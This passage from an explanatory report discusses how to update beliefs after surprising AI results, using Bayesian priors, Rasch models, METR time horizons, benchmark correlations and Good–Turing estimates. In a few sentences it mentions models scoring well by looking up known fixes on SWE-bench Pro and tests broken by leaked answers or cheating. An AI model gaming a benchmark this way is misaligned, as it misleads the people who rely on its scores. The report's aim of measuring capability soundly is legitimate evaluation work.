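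For time horizons, each unit can be one doubling. An observer expects a new model to have a horizon of 12 hours and thinks she could easily be off by a factor of two. A test with the same margin of error puts it at 192 hours, four doublings higher. If her prior and the test error are both normally distributed, her new estimate is 48 hours. If only the test error is heavy-tailed, it is about 18 hours, and if only the prior is, about 130.

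Assuming a heavy-tailed error means believing that tests of AI systems occasionally go badly wrong, for example because of leaked answers or cheating. An observer who believes this should move her estimate less for a reading of 10 than for a reading of 4, since the more extreme score looks more like the result of a broken test. Assuming a heavy-tailed prior means believing that developers occasionally produce a system far beyond the usual range. An observer who believes both ends up with two separate peaks in her estimate, one where the test failed and one where the system is extraordinary. Her average of 2 describes these beliefs poorly, and she would do better to report the two possibilities and their odds.

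Once a score has passed good checks for artefacts, a large error is less likely, and how far the estimate should move depends mainly on how much probability the prior gave to a leap. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, who write about combining old and new evidence in clinical trials, point out that we may have good prior information about a quantity's typical value and spread but very little about its tails. They recommend heavy-tailed priors because Bayes' theorem then automatically discards the prior when it turns out to be irrelevant, and they note that thin-tailed priors may deserve the name "dogmatic". The same argument applies to AI. From ten past releases we can estimate the size of an ordinary improvement, but we can't establish that a leap five times as large has a chance of one in a million rather than one in fifty.

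An observer who doesn't want to go as far as a Cauchy prior can mix two normal priors. She might assign 95% probability to an ordinary release, with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% to an exceptional one, with a standard deviation of 5. After a sound reading of 4, the probability that the release is exceptional rises from 5% to 37%, and her estimate of ability becomes 2.7. If she had initially assigned 20% to an exceptional release, her estimate would be about 3.4. The mixture makes her assumption about leaps explicit, so others can argue with it.

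### Success and failure are not mirror images

People judge success and failure by different rules. In a model that the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer set out in 1979, people assume that someone of high ability can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, while someone of low ability can only perform badly. A brilliant game of chess must therefore come from a strong player, but a bad game could come from a weak player or from a strong one with a headache.

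The model reverses the rule for morality. People assume that an honest person doesn't steal but that a thief behaves honestly most of the time, so they give one theft more weight than many honest days.

Chaz Firestone, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that machines, like people, may fail because of limits unrelated to the skill in question, such as the form in which they receive the material. ("Competence" is the psychologists' word for capability.) He also argued that a fair comparison should put similar constraints on both sides.

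Bayes' rule shows when this asymmetry is justified. In the earlier programming example, a success multiplies the odds that the model is able by 20, while a failure divides them by only 4.8, so it takes about two failures to cancel one success. If the prompting is so poor that an able model fails 60% of the time, it takes five failures.

A success is stronger evidence than a failure only if unable models seldom succeed. With lenient scoring, where an unable model passes 40% of the time and an able one 80%, a failure is stronger evidence, because it divides the odds that the model is able by three, while a success only doubles them.

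Even a sound test leaves a wide range of possible success rates when the sample is small. Ten failures in a row still allow a rate of up to about 26%, by the same calculation that allowed 2.3% after 128 failures. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with any rate from roughly 7% to 65% (a two-sided 95% interval), so the ability could be a curiosity that works once in fourteen tries or a tool that works two times in three.

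Those intervals assume ten independent attempts, but repeated runs on one task are far from independent. METR normally runs a model six times on each task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed its data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If runs were independent given the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. A system therefore succeeds or fails consistently on most tasks, so rerunning one adds little information. If the correlation between runs were 0.7, six runs would contain about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. With 60 runs, a tester learns more about general ability from 60 tasks than from ten tasks repeated six times.

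A success also doesn't show what the ability is. Voudouris, writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, gives the example of a cat that the naturalist George Romanes described in 1892. It opened a door by hanging from the handle with one paw, pressing the latch with the other and pushing the doorpost with its hind legs. The cat may have understood the mechanism, copied people, or hit on the movements by trial and error. It could probably open a slightly different door if it understood the mechanism, but probably not if it had learned by trial and error.

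Several language models read a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and correctly inferred that someone who had read only the label would expect chocolate. When the bag in the story was transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the models still answered chocolate. The first result was a real success at that story, but it didn't justify a higher estimate of the models' general ability to reason about beliefs.

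Claims about reliability resemble Reeder and Brewer's case of the thief, because a failure is more informative than a success. Suppose a developer claims that an agent handles customers' files correctly 99.9% of the time, while a sceptic thinks the rate is 90%. One error in ten trials is about 39 times as probable if the sceptic is right, whereas ten correct trials would favour the developer by less than 3 to 1. One failure can therefore be strong evidence that nobody should trust a system with something delicate.

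### Perfect scores

Psychologists developed item response theory to grade exams whose questions differ in difficulty. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and sets

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A test-taker whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. This is Elo's formula for chess in different units, with the task as the opponent.

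The usual way to estimate θ is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ability that makes the observed results most probable. In the Rasch model, this is the ability at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. If a model solves 8 of 10 tasks of difficulty 0, the estimate is the ability that gives it a 0.8 probability of success on each, which is θ = ln 4, or about 1.39.

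If it solves all ten, the expected number has to equal 10, and every probability has to equal 1. The formula gets closer and closer to 1 as θ grows but never reaches it. Whatever ability one proposes, a higher one fits the perfect score slightly better, so there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. (A model that fails everything has no finite estimate either, for the same reason in reverse.)

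A prior solves the problem by making very high abilities improbable to begin with. The estimate then depends on how strongly it does so. These are the most probable abilities under normal priors centred on 0:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimate after 8 of 10 | Estimate after 10 of 10 | Chance on a task of difficulty 3, after 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.63 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 2.65 | 41% |
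| 5 | 1.35 | 4.10 | 75% |
| No prior | 1.39 | no finite value | no finite estimate |

As the prior widens, the ability estimate after 8 successes in 10 converges on 1.39, but after 10 in 10 it keeps rising. A perfect score largely rules out low ability, but it barely changes what an observer believes about the upper end of the range. Two observers who agree completely about the test but start with different priors can therefore put the chance of success on a much harder task at 20% and 75%.

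Adding easy tasks does little about this, because a tester can't find the limit of a system's ability without setting tasks that are beyond it. With the narrowest prior, a model that solves 20 of 20 gets an estimate of 2.13 instead of 1.63. Adding one task of difficulty 3 that the model fails gives a finite estimate of about 2.96 even without a prior, though the standard error is still 1.2.

### METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

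METR's time horizon works on the same principle, with human working time in place of abstract difficulty. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do each task, averages their successful times, and then fits a curve for each model that relates its success rate to the human time. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation,

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

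and the 50% horizon is the time at which the log-odds are zero, or 2^(α/β). A model that solved every task would have no finite α and no finite horizon.

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release widely. METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It added the figure to its chart on 8 May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

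The interval is lopsided, as one would expect near a ceiling, extending from 0.9 doublings below 16 hours to 1.8 doublings above. The tasks therefore give a fairly firm lower limit on Mythos's horizon but only a loose upper one. The lower end also falls below 12 hours, the approximate horizon of its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6, but this is a poor reason to think the two models could be equal. METR (2026) says its intervals describe how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. Much of that uncertainty is common to any two models that attempt the same tasks, so it partly cancels when one compares them.

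The upper limit is loose because METR has few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks used in the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and Nguyen and Fithian put the longest task in the current suite at about 30 hours. How quickly success falls as tasks get longer also matters. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos an 80% horizon of 4 hours. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, its odds of success halve each time the human time doubles, from 4 to 1 at 4 hours to even at 16. It should then succeed on a 24-hour task 40% of the time, or 57% of the time if its true 50% horizon were 32 hours.

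To tell these two apart with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, METR would need about 50 independent tasks of that length. It typically has about four people attempt each task. At 24 hours per attempt, that comes to 4,800 hours of expert work before the model is tested, or more than two years for one person.

When few tasks lie near the limit of a system's ability, each result moves the estimate a lot. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, noted that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths relevant to the models it discussed, and that one or two more successes would raise a model's horizon significantly. If those 14 tasks alone determined the estimate, and the odds of success halved with each doubling of task length as above, going from 7 successes to 9 would raise the horizon by about 80%. In practice, the other tasks reduce the effect.

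Changes to the method have moved published estimates by comparable amounts. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20% after correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty on extreme parameter values that acts mathematically like a prior.

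METR (2026) acknowledges that better performance on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the curve has only two parameters. New successes on those tasks flatten the curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks, although the model has not become worse at any of them. Nguyen and Fithian avoid this by using one slope for all models, which predicted unseen results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

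They also dispute that equal steps on METR's scale are equal steps in ability. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in the horizon. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again for tasks of 50 or 100 hours. If it does, a small improvement beyond Mythos could look enormous.

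Outsiders who wanted to estimate Mythos's time horizon had to find a prior elsewhere. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, related METR's horizons for 19 models to their combined scores on other tests and estimated 16 hours. He was writing in April, a month before METR added its figure to the chart. Forecasting AI Futures, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, started from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and reached 87 hours. It also argued that the 50% horizon probably exceeded 40 hours, because Mythos had completed two of three research tasks that Anthropic thought would take a human expert longer than that. Two successes in three attempts are compatible with any success rate from 9% to 99%, so the task results add very little.

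If both outsiders' estimates are uncertain by one doubling either way, and METR's interval is treated as a rough bell curve with a wider right-hand side, combining METR's measurement with each estimate leaves Donahue's at 16 hours and lowers the other from 87 to about 34. The gap between them shrinks from more than fivefold to about twofold, so the measurement settles part of the disagreement. But if METR's warning means that "at least 16 hours" should count only as a lower bound, the estimate of 87 hardly moves, because its holder already thought anything below 16 hours very unlikely. The agreement between Donahue and METR is also weaker support than it looks, because a model with a horizon of 40 hours could have produced the same reading of "at least 16".

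Tests with a higher ceiling would help more than further argument about priors. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. This kind of task has no perfect score, because a training time can always improve. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new METR measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks far longer than the original ones and some that require judgement. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

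Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that long horizons mislead even where the curve is sound. He cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated from Anthropic's index of general capability to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam compares such extrapolations with records of how researchers inside AI companies use the models. In that work, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where Naam adjusted the figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that the extrapolated horizons at the same success rate are 41 and 33 times as long.

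Part of this gap comes from the way METR measures time. Its human testers start without background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. METR also chooses tasks that a program can score, and has found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result. So an observer could be right to raise her estimate of Mythos on METR's kind of task by several doublings, but her estimate of its usefulness to a researcher by much less.

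## What does the result say about abilities not yet tested?

When a model does surprisingly well at mathematics, people want to know whether it can also write software, plan an experiment or break into a computer, which testers may not have measured yet. The best evidence is how abilities have correlated in earlier models, since a model that is good at one thing is usually, though not reliably, good at others.

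### How closely scores move together

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models that have attempted both. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for two from different categories.

The correlation between two abilities determines how much a surprise in one should change expectations about the other. Suppose a new model scores two standard deviations above the average model in mathematics. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation with coding is 0.68, the model's expected coding score is about 1.4 standard deviations above average, give or take about 0.7. The chance that it is no better than average at coding is only 3%.

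In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explains this. In people, the largest common component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. In AI models it looks larger. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had all taken the same 12 benchmarks, and found that one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found only about half, probably because its benchmarks were more varied. They included tests of video understanding and computer use, while Zhu left out the one benchmark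 with images.

Much of this common component is the passage of time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything, so a comparison that includes both will find high correlations even between skills that have little to do with each other. In Zhu's data, release date alone explained half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. (Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points before running the analysis, and reports the 14.9-point drop as a failed prediction.)

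A capability surprise is usually a departure from the trend, so the correlations that matter are those that remain after removing the effect of date. If date affects each benchmark only through the common factor, removing its effect lowers the average correlation in Zhu's data from 0.79 to roughly 0.65. An observer who already expected progress should therefore raise their estimates of untested abilities by less than the raw correlations suggest.

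### One ability or many that developers improve together

Epoch AI's article describes two worlds that could produce these correlations. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one.

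Benchmark scores look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds, but a surprise has different implications for untested abilities in each. Suppose an observer thinks that 90% of a surprise would carry over to an unrelated ability in the deep world and 10% in the contingent one. If she finds the two worlds equally likely, she should raise her forecast for that ability by half the surprise, while expecting the actual carryover to be either nearly all or nearly none. Finding out which skills the developer worked on would help her tell the two worlds apart more than another mathematics test would.

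Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second component, which its author named "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and multi-step office tasks, but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic, which has concentrated on coding agents. The component is only borderline significant. The author considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence for the contingent world, although they might spend heavily even if the training generalised well.

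He suggests investigating the question with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, but outsiders don't know what the training data contained. He also suspects that benchmarks that the top models do badly on get more attention, which would bias any collection of supposedly unusual tests.

The number of factors that researchers find depends on which models and benchmarks they include. Studies that Zhu cites found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method, explains one reason. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that every model in the sample has or that every model lacks. So if no earlier model could do something, the correlations among earlier models contain no information about whether the new one can.

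Even when a single factor dominates, using several can improve predictions somewhat. Zhu hid one economic benchmark (a test that imitates paid professional work) at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. Three factors predicted better than one, but the mean squared error fell by only 0.037, on a scale where guessing the average every time gives an error of about 1. With another family of prediction methods, one factor did better than three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the statistical method behind Epoch's single index, acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe a model, but reports that it predicts most benchmark scores well.

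### Uneven ability within one model

The claim that language models have only one to three underlying abilities conflicts less than the ADeLe Team suggests with the claim that their abilities are "jagged", or strikingly uneven. The team says it is inconsistent to hold both. But a correlation compares models with one another, while jaggedness compares one model's results on different tasks. If the models that answer more legal questions also read clock faces better, the two rankings would match perfectly, yet every model might pass a bar exam and read clocks worse than a child.

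Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave 758 management consultants realistic tasks and let only some of the consultants use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked faster and did better. On a business problem chosen because the model handled it badly, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without.

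Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this as a problem of information. Gans, an economist, places tasks along a line so that similar tasks are close together. The AI knows the correct answer at scattered points and fills in the rest by drawing a straight line between neighbouring ones. The true answers wander randomly between those points. The AI is therefore reliable close to something it knows and least reliable halfway across a gap. At a distance d from one end of a gap of length X, its expected squared error is

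d(X − d) / X

which reaches a maximum of X/4 in the middle.

Suppose two gaps have lengths 2 and 8. The average gap is 5, but a user whose tasks are spread evenly along the line will spend 80% of her time in the long gap, so the average gap she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. Doubling the number of known points would halve both gaps but still leave her in the longer ones 80% of the time. Both before and after the doubling, a benchmark with one question per gap would make the AI look better than she finds it.

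### How beliefs spread to nearby tasks

The user in Gans's model can't see where the known points are, so she has to learn from experience where the AI makes mistakes. Gans represents her beliefs with a Gaussian process, which is a way of holding beliefs about many related quantities at once. For every task she has an expected error and a variance, and for every pair of tasks she has a covariance, which expresses how similar she thinks they are. After she tries task A and observes an error y, her beliefs about task B change as follows:

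new expected error on B = old expected error on B + [cov(A, B) / (var(A) + noise)] × (y − expected error on A)

new variance on B = old variance on B − cov(A, B)² / (var(A) + noise)

Here "noise" is the variance of her measurement, since checking one answer is an imperfect guide to the AI's usual error.

A lawyer is considering using an AI to summarise contracts (A) and court judgments (B). On some scale, she expects an error of 3 on each, with a variance of 1, and the noise is 0.25. She uses the AI for a task only if the expected error plus one standard deviation is at most 2.5. At first this sum is 4 for both tasks, so she uses it for neither. She then tries a new version on a contract as an experiment, and the error is only 1.

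For contracts, her expected error drops to 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The sum is 1.85, so she starts using the AI for contracts. What she does with judgments, which she hasn't tested, depends on how similar she thought the two tasks were:

| Covariance between A and B | Expected error on B | Standard deviation | Sum | Does she use it for B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 2.42 | Yes |
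| 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.89 | 3.09 | No |
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | No |

So one surprise on contracts can be enough for her to trust the AI with judgments, or it can leave her belief about judgments unchanged, depending on the covariance she chose. Tasks that seem alike to her might not be alike for the AI. The second formula also doesn't contain y, so an error of 1 and an error of 3 reduce her uncertainty about judgments by the same amount. Even a very surprising result therefore can't make her doubt her assumptions about which tasks are alike, though in practice it probably should.

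The bottom row of the table leads to Gans's result about hidden improvements. Suppose a user learns only from the tasks she gives the AI, and thinks tasks beyond a certain distance from those are unrelated to them. If a new version improves only on the distant tasks, she will behave as if it had not improved until she tries one, which she may never do. Gans calls this an abstention trap. An improvement on tasks close to those she already gives the AI can lead her to expect more of it on tasks further away, as in the top row.

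The paper is purely theoretical. It assumes that new versions never get worse at anything, but real ones sometimes do. It also leaves out what people learn from others, as OpenAI did when a user tweeted that GPT-3 could make websites. The more varied the users are, the less likely they are to all share a blind spot. Testing teams are at more risk, because a small team may well stop running a test after several models have failed it badly.

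### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

Similarity between tasks can be measured. Voudouris gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven on roads with varying numbers of bends and in varying amounts of fog. From its successes and failures, a tester can estimate how well it handles bends and how well it handles fog, then predict how it would do on an unfamiliar winding road in thick fog.

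Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating how much of one thing a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental skills such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. For example, a standard puzzle about a person's false belief might be rated 4 for modelling minds and 0 for arithmetic.

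GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five human raters. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the questions.

On these scales, a model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, as in the Rasch model. Ability in natural science is estimated by keeping only questions where no other demand is rated higher than the science demand, then fitting a curve to the success rate at each level. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 and got 62% of those questions right. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. So the scales separate capability from performance. Unlike factor analysis, they also don't depend on which other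 models are in the comparison.

The researchers trained a separate program to predict each model's results. The program estimates the chance that the model will answer a question correctly, using the question's 18 ratings and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. The standard measure of such predictions is the AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A coin toss scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question.

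| What the program had not seen | AUROC from the ratings | AUROC from a language model trained on the question text |
|---|---|---|
| The individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | much lower than on familiar questions |

The last row is the closest to the situation after a surprise, and a score of 0.75 makes the predictions useful but far from certain. Accuracy on unseen benchmarks fell mainly for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and were the strongest in the study. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because there were too few very hard questions, since the best models still often succeeded at level 5. This is the ceiling problem again, and it makes the method least accurate for the models most likely to surprise anyone. The ADeLe Team, which includes the same researchers, acknowledges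 that far more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

The ratings also show which abilities tend to improve together. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length, even small ones, were better at logic and arithmetic, and also at picking out relevant information and modelling other people's minds, though only about 300 questions tested the modelling of minds. So if a surprise comes from better reasoning, an observer should raise her estimates much more for other tasks that require reasoning than for tasks that require knowing a lot of facts.

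A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it tests. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with the abilities their questions require, and gave nine a validity of 0%. A record score on a "reasoning" test may therefore mainly reflect something other than reasoning.

### Expectations borrowed from people

Most people who see an AI do something impressive have no correlations or rubrics to consult, so they rely on what they know about other people. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such predictions. Participants saw a question, learned whether a person or a language model had answered it correctly, and judged whether the same person or model would get a second question right. The researchers collected almost 19,000 judgements, covering 79 tasks from two large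 benchmarks.

The judgements were regular enough for a program to predict. Participants did well when the first answer came from a person and much worse when it came from a model. They also changed their beliefs more after a wrong answer from a model than after a right one.

The researchers then worked out which questions people would entrust to each model if they followed this pattern. Where mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on those questions. For example, suppose a user needs 95% reliability and sees a large model solve a difficult integral. Nearly everyone who can do that can also work out a percentage, so she gives the model her percentage problems. If it gets only 90% of them right, it isn't reliable enough for her. If she had seen a small model fail the integral, she would have done the percentages herself.

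In *Human Learning about AI* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux call the underlying habit projection: people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, so they treat an AI's failure on an easy task, or its success on a hard one, as strong evidence about its overall ability. In their laboratory experiments, this distorted participants' beliefs in predictable ways and could lead them to make poor choices about when to use an AI. They also ran a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, comparing answers that were equally unhelpful but differed in how much they resembled what a person might have said. Potential users who saw the less human-like answers trusted the chatbot less and were less likely to use it again.

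Bayes' rule shows how far wrong a user can go by judging a model as if it were a person. A user might think there is a 50% chance that a model can analyse contracts, and then see it miscount the letters in a word. If 1% of people who can analyse contracts would make that error, and 10% of those who can't, applying those rates to the model lowers the probability to 9%. But if 30% of models that can analyse contracts would miscount, and 40% of those that can't, the probability should be 43%.

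A surprising success can lead people to overestimate a model's other abilities. When a person proves a research-level theorem, that is excellent evidence that they can check an invoice. For a model trained heavily on proofs, the likelihood ratio may be close to 1, which would make the proof almost no evidence about invoices. For the same reason, high scores on written biology questions are weak evidence that a model could help a novice do laboratory work. Researchers have since tested this directly with a randomised trial in a wet lab.

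Both studies began when GPT-4 was among the best models, and people may have learned since then to expect odd combinations of skill and failure. The participants' intuitions were reasonable, because they work for judging people. An observer can correct for them by checking how often earlier models with one ability also had the other.

### Abilities that nobody had listed

All of these methods can make predictions only about abilities that someone has named. Some users of GPT-4's base version (the model before OpenAI trained it to act as a chat assistant) have reported that it could identify them from their drafts. When Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had the model simulate a conversation to help with some writing, the simulated character repeatedly insisted that the text was by Drexler. These reports are anecdotes, and the model may have been trained on a lot of a well-known author's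 writing. Still, few testers would have thought to check for this ability.

Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't help here. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. An ability that nobody has thought of has no prior at all, because it isn't among the hypotheses. Suppose a tester thinks there is an 80% chance that a model will continue a draft sensibly and a 20% chance that it will wander off the subject. Instead, the model names the draft's author. She gave this no probability under either hypothesis, so applying the rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

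Philosophers and economists call the change she needs to make "growing awareness". Karni and Vierø (2013), in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, derive a rule for it from assumptions about how a person's choices between bets should stay consistent as she becomes aware of more possibilities. Under this rule, when she adds a new possibility, she lowers the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same.

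For example, a tester wants to know how a model broke into a practice computer network. She gives a 60% chance that it found a new flaw in the software and a 40% chance that it recalled a published one. A colleague then suggests that it might have prompted another program to reveal a password. She gives this 20%, a figure the rule doesn't determine, so the other two fall to 48% and 32%, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. If she later rules out the password explanation, ordinary conditioning returns her to 60% and 40%. The rule is called "reverse" because conditioning on the new possibility being false recovers the old beliefs.

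Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you had not thought of. This new possibility should make an affair less likely relative to friendship, because it explains why two people who are only friends might behave this way.

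Suppose you put the chance of an affair at 10%, and thought a secret visit had a 50% chance if there was an affair but only 0.6% if they were friends. After the visit, the chance of an affair is about 90%. If you then think of a party and realise that friends would have had a 6% chance of paying such a visit, the chance of an affair falls to about 48%. The reverse Bayesian rule would have kept the ratio of affair to friendship at 9 to 1.

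A defender of the rule could say that the change happened in two steps, first a growth of awareness that left the ratios alone and then a reassessment of the evidence. The rule would then cover only the first step, and the ratios would change only in the second.

Suppose someone believed that Claude Opus 4.8 was far better at coding than Opus 4.6 because of its score on SWE-bench Pro, and had never considered that a model might look up the known fix. Once she learns of this possibility, she should doubt the score and also find it relatively more likely that the two models are close in ability. In Cursor's sealed rerun, Opus 4.8's score fell far more than Opus 4.6's, which supported this change in view. The reverse Bayesian rule is a sensible default when the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare. When it does, the observer has to return to her evidence and work out the likelihoods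 again.

### Estimating what is still unseen

A tester can also prepare for unlisted abilities by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". She can't say what evidence such an ability would produce, but she can estimate how much probability to reserve from how often new abilities have been turning up. Alan Turing found a way to make this kind of estimate during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It is now a standard method for estimating how many species or words a sample has missed.

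The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before is

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose testers give a model 400 varied prompts and record which ability each one shows. If 20 abilities appear exactly once, the chance that the next prompt will show a new ability is about 20/400, or 5%.

To see why, imagine shuffling the 400 probes. The last one shows something new only if its ability appears nowhere else among the 400. Twenty probes meet this condition, so the last probe shows something new in 5% of shuffles, and the next probe should be much like the last one. Abilities that appeared ten times don't enter the calculation, however many there are.

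The estimate is fairly rough. If 10 other abilities appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%. The estimate also doesn't show how many abilities are missing. The 5% could come from 50 abilities that each turn up once in 1,000 probes, or from 5,000 that each turn up once in 100,000. In the second case, another 400 probes would find about 20 of them and hardly reduce the chance of finding more.

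Good and Turing assumed that the observations are independent draws from a fixed population. Tests of AI systems break this assumption in several ways, which usually makes the estimate too low. For example, testers tend to write prompts in families. If the 400 probes consist of 40 ideas with ten variations each, most abilities will appear about ten times and hardly any will appear once. The estimate will be close to zero, even though the team has tried only 40 ideas. Counting ideas instead of prompts would give a better estimate.

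Testers also choose what to try from things they have already thought of. A biologist, a teenager and a fraudster would each try a different range of things. If users' prompts did resemble the testers' probes, a 5% estimate would mean that around 50,000 of the first million prompts showed something the testers had missed, many of them the same things. Because users' prompts are more varied, the true figure could be much higher. The formula also doesn't apply to the results of automated search, in which one program looks for unusual behaviour in another, because such a search deliberately departs from random sampling.

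The count also depends on how the testers divide up abilities. Translating Finnish into Welsh and translating Finnish into Irish could be two abilities seen once each or one ability seen twice. If the testers merged the 20 abilities seen once into 10 abilities seen twice, the estimate would drop from 5% to zero without any change in the model. They should therefore choose their categories before they look at the results.

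Giving the model new tools, a better harness or further training changes the population being sampled. A Good–Turing estimate covers only the abilities the old set-up could bring out, so testers would have to start counting again. The estimate also gives every new ability the same weight, although a 5% chance of discovering that a model writes good limericks is no cause for concern and a 0.1% chance per prompt of discovering that it can take over a hospital's computers is.

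## Is the new system exceptional, or was the baseline too low?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company offered it only to selected partners. Anthropic (2026) said the model could reshape cybersecurity. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Two companies may have made the same leap at nearly the same time. Or earlier models may have been closer to Mythos than their scores suggested, in which case comparing Mythos with those scores would exaggerate the leap.

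A baseline can be too low because the test gave no credit for partial progress, because testers gave earlier systems too small a budget or poor tools, or because nobody was tracking the ability.

### Partial progress and pass-or-fail scores

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the attempt. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability p²⁰.

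| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 20 steps | Average steps completed before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7.9 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 12.2 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 18.0 |

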